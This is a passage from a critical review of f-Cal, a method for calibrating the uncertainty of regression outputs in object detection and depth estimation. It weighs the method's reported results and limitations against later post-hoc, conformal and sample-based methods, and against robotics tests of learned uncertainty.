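f-Cal improved calibration without making the estimates less accurate on Bokeh, as did f-Cal-KL on Cityscapes. On KITTI detection, however, mAP fell from 54.5 to 51.9 with f-Cal-KL and to 48.0 with f-Cal-Wass, which contradicts the statement in the caption of the ICRA paper's main table that f-Cal "improves calibration without sacrificing deterministic performance". Temperature scaling kept mAP at 54.5 because it never changes the boxes. For depth, f-Cal-KL raised the typical error only slightly, from 2.85 m to 2.91 m, but f-Cal-Wass raised it to 3.20 m. *From Big to Small* reports errors between 2.76 m and 2.85 m for the original BTS network, depending on its backbone.

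mAP averages over stricter and looser requirements for how well a predicted box must overlap the true one. With f-Cal-Wass, the KITTI score at the loosest requirement, 50% overlap, barely moved, from 78.5 to 77.8. At 75% overlap it dropped from 62.9 to 53.1. The detector was still finding the cars but placing its boxes less precisely, which is a real cost for a method meant to improve measurements.

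Elsewhere in the paper, Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off and attribute it to a wrong noise model. They argue that real annotation errors are not Gaussian, so the network can't satisfy both parts of the loss at once. Their only experimental support is the Gamma test on synthetic images. The heavy-tailed residuals on KITTI are compatible with this explanation but, as noted above, have another possible cause. A more direct test would have been to train on KITTI with a different noise family and see whether accuracy recovered. The appendix includes code for Laplace noise but no driving results with it.

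In the second NLL baseline, training the whole network on the NLL with no calibration term also reduced KITTI mAP, to 51.8. f-Cal for detection uses the NLL as its accuracy term and retrains the second stage of the detector, including the part that places the boxes. f-Cal-KL's loss of accuracy may therefore come from the NLL rather than the calibration term. f-Cal-Wass lost almost four points more, which the NLL alone does not explain. On Cityscapes, both versions of f-Cal were more accurate than the second NLL baseline, which scored 36.2.

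How much accuracy f-Cal loses also depends on λ, the weight of the calibration term. Bhatt and colleagues varied λ for depth estimation and plotted accuracy against ECE. At similar accuracy, f-Cal had a lower ECE than the other methods, which is better evidence than any single row of the table. For the table, they picked the λ for each method that they thought best balanced accuracy and calibration. Someone who cared more about accuracy might have picked differently. Feng and colleagues' loss also has a weight for its calibration term, although Bhatt and colleagues believe f-Cal is the first method to make this trade-off easy to control with one parameter.

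Temperature scaling also beat f-Cal on the scores for consistency (not being overconfident). For one of these, Bhatt and colleagues modified mAP so that a detection counts as correct if the true box lies inside the predicted confidence region, for regions from 70% to 99.9%. On KITTI, temperature scaling scored 77.4, f-Cal-Wass 73.5, f-Cal-KL 70.5, and the network trained entirely on the NLL 35.1. The top three ranked in the same order on Cityscapes. f-Cal's lower scores mean that true boxes fell outside its predicted regions more often, or that it detected fewer objects correctly in the first place. They don't show that temperature scaling was better calibrated, because inflating σ raises such scores.

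### Stated limitations and missing tests

The thesis lists three limitations. f-Cal needs a large K, which is a problem for networks that output a single number per image unless the mini-batches are very large. Its performance depends on choosing the right noise family. It also only works for families that have a standard form, such as z for the Gaussian, and a formula for the distance to the target.

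In a separate experiment in the thesis, Bhatt trained a detector on four KITTI classes and tried to recognize objects from three other classes as unknown. The detector tended to classify these objects as "background", and recognition improved when he excluded that class from the comparison.

None of these experiments used f-Cal's outputs in a planner, tracker or sensor-fusion system. The ICRA paper only notes that such systems could use them. This is surprising, because members of the same group had argued for testing uncertainty in use a year before f-Cal appeared. In *Probabilistic Object Detection*, Bhatt, Bansal and colleagues (2020) wrote that uncertainty estimates need calibration to the task that uses them, "not necessarily to ground-truth data". They also ran a small test in which a Kalman filter tracked objects using the detector's predicted uncertainty as its measurement noise.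 The average gap between σ and the size of the error fell from 0.625 to 0.551 pixels. That is weak evidence of better calibration, because for Gaussian errors this gap is smallest when σ is about a third too small.

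## What later work says about the method

Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a test of f-Cal. Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff (2022) mention it as an earlier method in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection*, but do not include it in their experiments. They write that f-Cal and Cui and colleagues' loss have the advantage of needing no separate calibration data, but the drawback of requiring users to retrain the whole network. Both points are a little overstated, since Bhatt and colleagues used some validation images and retrained only part of their detector.

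Repeating the driving experiments would take some work. On the project page, Bhatt and colleagues still write that code and pretrained models "will be made available here". So far they have posted a snippet of the loss and a notebook with a toy problem, which is not the Bokeh task from the paper. Their GitHub repository has three commits and no releases. The loss is short enough to rewrite from the paper, but the trained detectors and depth networks would be harder to replace because the results also depend on the starting weights, on λ and on when training stopped.

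### Paull's next method drops the Gaussian

f-Cal needs the user to choose a noise family in advance, and Paull soon worked on a method that doesn't. Harakeh, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Regression Predictive Distributions with Sample Networks*, a team that includes Paull, built a network called SampleNet. Instead of a mean and a σ, it outputs M guesses ŷ₁ to ŷ_M for each input. Together the guesses form the predicted distribution, which can be skewed or have several peaks. Training minimizes the energy score, which for a single number is

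ES = (1/M) Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ|

The first term of the energy score is the average distance between the guesses and the label, and it pulls every guess towards the label. The second is half the average distance between guesses, and it rewards the network for spreading them out. Like the NLL, the energy score is strictly proper.

Suppose a pixel on the edge of a car is equally likely to show the car, 10 m away, or a wall at 30 m. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance is centred on 20 m, where there is nothing, with a standard deviation of 10 m. Its expected energy score is about 6.0, where lower is better. SampleNet can put half its samples at 10 m and half at 30 m, for a score of 5.

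With this freedom, some of the guesses may fit outliers in the training data, so Harakeh and colleagues add a penalty for departing from a chosen shape, such as a Gaussian. They normalize the guesses first so that the penalty affects the shape of the distribution but not its width. The user therefore still chooses a noise family, though only as a preference, and has to tune the strength of the penalty.

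SampleNet was the best method or statistically tied with the best on all 15 regression datasets by energy score, and on 12 of them by NLL. Its results for depth estimation on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, were more mixed. Its typical error was slightly lower than that of a β-NLL network (0.376 m against 0.383 m), and its test NLL was 1.40, while the three competing methods all scored 7 or higher. But its energy score was slightly worse than those of all three.

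The figures reported by Harakeh and colleagues, taken at face value, suggest that SampleNet is overconfident about depth, although the researchers count its narrower depth distributions as a strength. SampleNet's average predicted variance was 0.0115, while its squared error averaged about 0.14, about twelve times as much. For the competing methods, the squared error was three to five times the predicted variance.

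Fourteen months after arguing that calibration requires a constraint across examples, Paull had co-written SampleNet, a method for predicting distributions that has no such constraint. Its energy score and shape penalty both work on one example at a time. SampleNet therefore bears on the argument for f-Cal, though the paper doesn't cite f-Cal and isn't a test of it.

### Correcting detectors after training

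Küppers and colleagues applied post-hoc recalibration to two detectors, one of them a Faster R-CNN with a 101-layer backbone like the one in the f-Cal experiments. They used Berkeley DeepDrive, a driving dataset, and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They fitted the corrections on half of each dataset's validation images and tested them on the other half.

The best correction depended on the score. For the Faster R-CNN on Berkeley DeepDrive, the average gap between stated and actual coverage was 4.0 percentage points before correction. Isotonic regression reduced it to 1.7 points, but temperature scaling increased it to 6.1. A second score, based on the grouped check that Levi and colleagues recommend, measures the average mismatch between σ and the actual errors. This mismatch was 45% before correction, 30% after isotonic regression and 18% after temperature scaling. In the other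 three combinations of detector and dataset, it was between 7% and 18% after temperature scaling.

The two scores probably disagree because the errors are not Gaussian. Küppers and colleagues found that the Faster R-CNN's errors on COCO looked much more like a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. If box errors followed a Cauchy distribution, f-Cal's target for the mean of z² would make no sense, because a few huge errors would dominate the average in every batch. Real errors are less extreme, partly because Küppers and colleagues only count boxes that overlap the true box by at least half. Still, their finding independently supports Bhatt and colleagues' suspicion that a Gaussian is the wrong model for boxes.

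Küppers and colleagues also tried a correction that adjusts the multiplier to each predicted box. In most of their comparisons, it did no better than the single multiplier used in temperature scaling, and they found no strong link between miscalibration and a box's position or shape.

Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, studied EfficientDet, a small, fast detector, on KITTI and Berkeley DeepDrive. They didn't test f-Cal either. Their detector was badly underconfident, because the range within one σ of the estimate contained 99% of true values instead of 68%. NLL training therefore doesn't always produce the overconfidence that f-Cal was designed to fix.

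Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues' best correction divides the errors by the object's size, then fits a separate isotonic curve for each box coordinate and each type of object. It cut the calibration error (ECE) from 0.384 to 0.025 on KITTI and from 0.323 to 0.017 on Berkeley DeepDrive, without changing the predicted boxes. Their ECE measure differs from f-Cal's, so the numbers are not comparable. The corrected errors may also be somewhat too low, since they describe fitting the curves on the validation images and mention no separate set for scoring them.

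A single multiplier did nearly as well, but only when fitted by the right rule. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues chose the multiplier that minimized the NLL, the calibration error on KITTI was 0.194. When they minimized the average absolute gap between σ and the size of the error, it fell to 0.047. If Bhatt and colleagues fitted their temperature by NLL, as is usual, a different rule might have narrowed f-Cal's lead in ECE, but at the expense of a higher NLL. On Berkeley DeepDrive, the second rule raised the NLL from 3.69 to 4.72, probably because the smaller σ meant that the largest errors were many standard deviations in size.

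EfficientDet trained with ordinary NLL also predicts greater uncertainty in the locations of partly hidden objects, as Bhatt and colleagues show for f-Cal in their KITTI sequence. On Berkeley DeepDrive, excluding traffic lights and signs, the average σ was 34% lower for visible objects than for partly hidden ones, and 40% lower after calibration.

### Penalties during training against corrections afterwards

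Dheur (2025), in *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning*, compared post-hoc methods with training penalties on 57 tabular datasets, a comparison the detector studies did not make. Several of the penalties work on the same principle as f-Cal, which was not among them. Like the extension of f-Cal to other noise families, they start from u, the predicted probability of a value below the true one. They penalize the network directly if the u values across many examples are not uniformly distributed.

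The comparison was fairly favorable to the penalty methods. Dheur added the data held out for the post-hoc methods to the penalty methods' training set. Dheur also tuned each penalty's weight on validation data, choosing the best-calibrated setting that worsened the CRPS, a general score of forecast quality, by no more than 10%.

Post-hoc methods still produced significantly better calibration than penalties, whichever type of network they started from. However, for networks trained on the NLL, every penalty significantly improved calibration without harming the CRPS, the NLL or sharpness. Post-hoc correction tended to worsen the CRPS, and the simpler correction curves also worsened the NLL, although a smoothed curve avoided most of that damage. Combining a penalty with post-hoc correction did not significantly improve calibration, and it worsened both the CRPS and the NLL.

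Dheur therefore recommends post-hoc methods where calibration is critical, and penalties where the user also wants to protect the other scores. The thesis also builds recalibration into training, which improved the NLL while preserving calibration. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to images, since the experiments used simple networks and tabular data.

Dheur explains the advantage of post-hoc methods by proving that one form of recalibration is a special case of *conformal prediction*, which turns held-out errors into intervals with a coverage guarantee. In its simplest form, the user sorts the absolute errors on n held-out examples and takes the k-th smallest as the half-width of every future interval, with

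k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the share of misses the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. For 300 held-out examples and 95% intervals, k is 286. If new examples come from the same source as the held-out ones, the interval contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − α, whatever the network and the noise distribution. A penalty computed on training errors can't offer this, because the network has already fitted those examples. But the guarantee is only an average over all inputs. A car's intervals could fail for every hidden pedestrian and still meet it.

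Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) argue for learning uncertainty during training in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*. They work on a nuclear engineering problem, predicting the heat flux at which boiling water stops cooling a heated tube properly. They had 22,872 measurements, aimed for 95% intervals and used 300 examples for the conformal methods. They didn't test f-Cal, but one of their networks also trains with a penalty computed across a batch. The network outputs a lower and an upper bound for each example, and the penalty applies when too few of the true values in the batch fall within their bounds.

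| Method | Typical error of the estimate | Average interval | Coverage on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 10.1% | ±31.4% | 93.1% |
| Conformal, width adapted to the input | 10.1% | ±22.8% | 96.9% |
| Network that learns a mean and a variance | 10.8% | ±20.8% | 97.2% |
| Bayesian version of that network | 11.1% | ±17.5% | 95.6% |
| Network with a batch-level coverage penalty | 10.1% | −19.2% to +28.7% | 96.0% |

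The learned variances reached 95% coverage with narrower intervals than conformal prediction, though with slightly lower accuracy. The network with the coverage penalty lost no accuracy, but its intervals were slightly wider on average than the adapted conformal ones. The constant-width intervals fell short of 95% coverage despite the guarantee. This can happen because the guarantee applies to average coverage over possible held-out sets, and with 300 examples the coverage from any one set typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points.

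Cazzola and colleagues argue that learning uncertainty during training makes a network represent the physics better, because its intervals widen in the transition between two types of boiling failure. But the adapted conformal intervals widened there too, so this pattern doesn't favour either approach. Cazzola and colleagues also discarded any variance-learning networks that missed 95% coverage when evaluated, so in practice both approaches relied on data that the network had not trained on.

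### Does a learned σ help the robot?

Better calibration scores matter to a robot only if they lead to improvements in what it does next, and Bhatt and colleagues did not test this for f-Cal. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, ran such a test with post-hoc methods. The methods corrected both a detector's confidence that it had found an object and its σ for the object's position. Küppers then fed the corrected outputs into a tracker that follows objects through driving video, using a Kalman filter for their positions, and concludes that calibration significantly improved the tracking.

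Jantos, Weiss and Steinbrener compared learned and fixed uncertainty more directly in *Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation* (2025). Their drone inspects a power pole. A network estimates the position and orientation of the pole's insulators from camera images, and a Kalman filter combines these estimates with motion sensor data to locate the drone. The researchers froze the trained network and added two small output branches for σ, trained with the NLL on synthetic images. The branches increased processing time by only 0.6%.

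In the baseline filter, Jantos and colleagues used a fixed σ for every image, 3 cm for position and 2° for rotation, based on the network's average errors on validation images. Replacing these values with the learned σ made no useful difference. Over five simulated flights, the drone's average position error was 0.140 m with the fixed σ and 0.141 m with the learned one. Over seven real flights, it was 0.172 m with the fixed σ and 0.179 m with the learned one, which was worse on six of the seven.

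The gain came from instead using σ to choose the anchor, the one insulator that the filter has to treat as a fixed reference point. When Jantos and colleagues switched the anchor at each step to the insulator with the smallest σ, the error fell to 0.126 m in simulation and 0.146 m on the real flights. A fixed σ can't be used to choose the anchor because it is the same for every insulator.

Learned uncertainty clearly helped a real robot, but switching anchors only requires σ to rank the insulators correctly, not to be calibrated as f-Cal intends. If every σ were three times too large, the filter would choose the same anchors. The learned σ values do seem to have been too large, since in a simulated test flight the intervals that should have held 95% of true values held 99% or more in 11 of 18 cases. Calibrated values might have beaten the fixed σ even without switching, but Jantos and colleagues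 did not try recalibrating the learned σ values.

They also simulated flights around household objects, this time using the learned σ both in the filter and to reject doubtful measurements. Compared with a fixed-σ filter, the average position error fell from 0.425 m to 0.311 m, and the rotation error from 25.5° to 11.7°. The fixed-σ filter had no outlier rejection, so the improvement could come from better weighting, from discarding bad readings, or from both.
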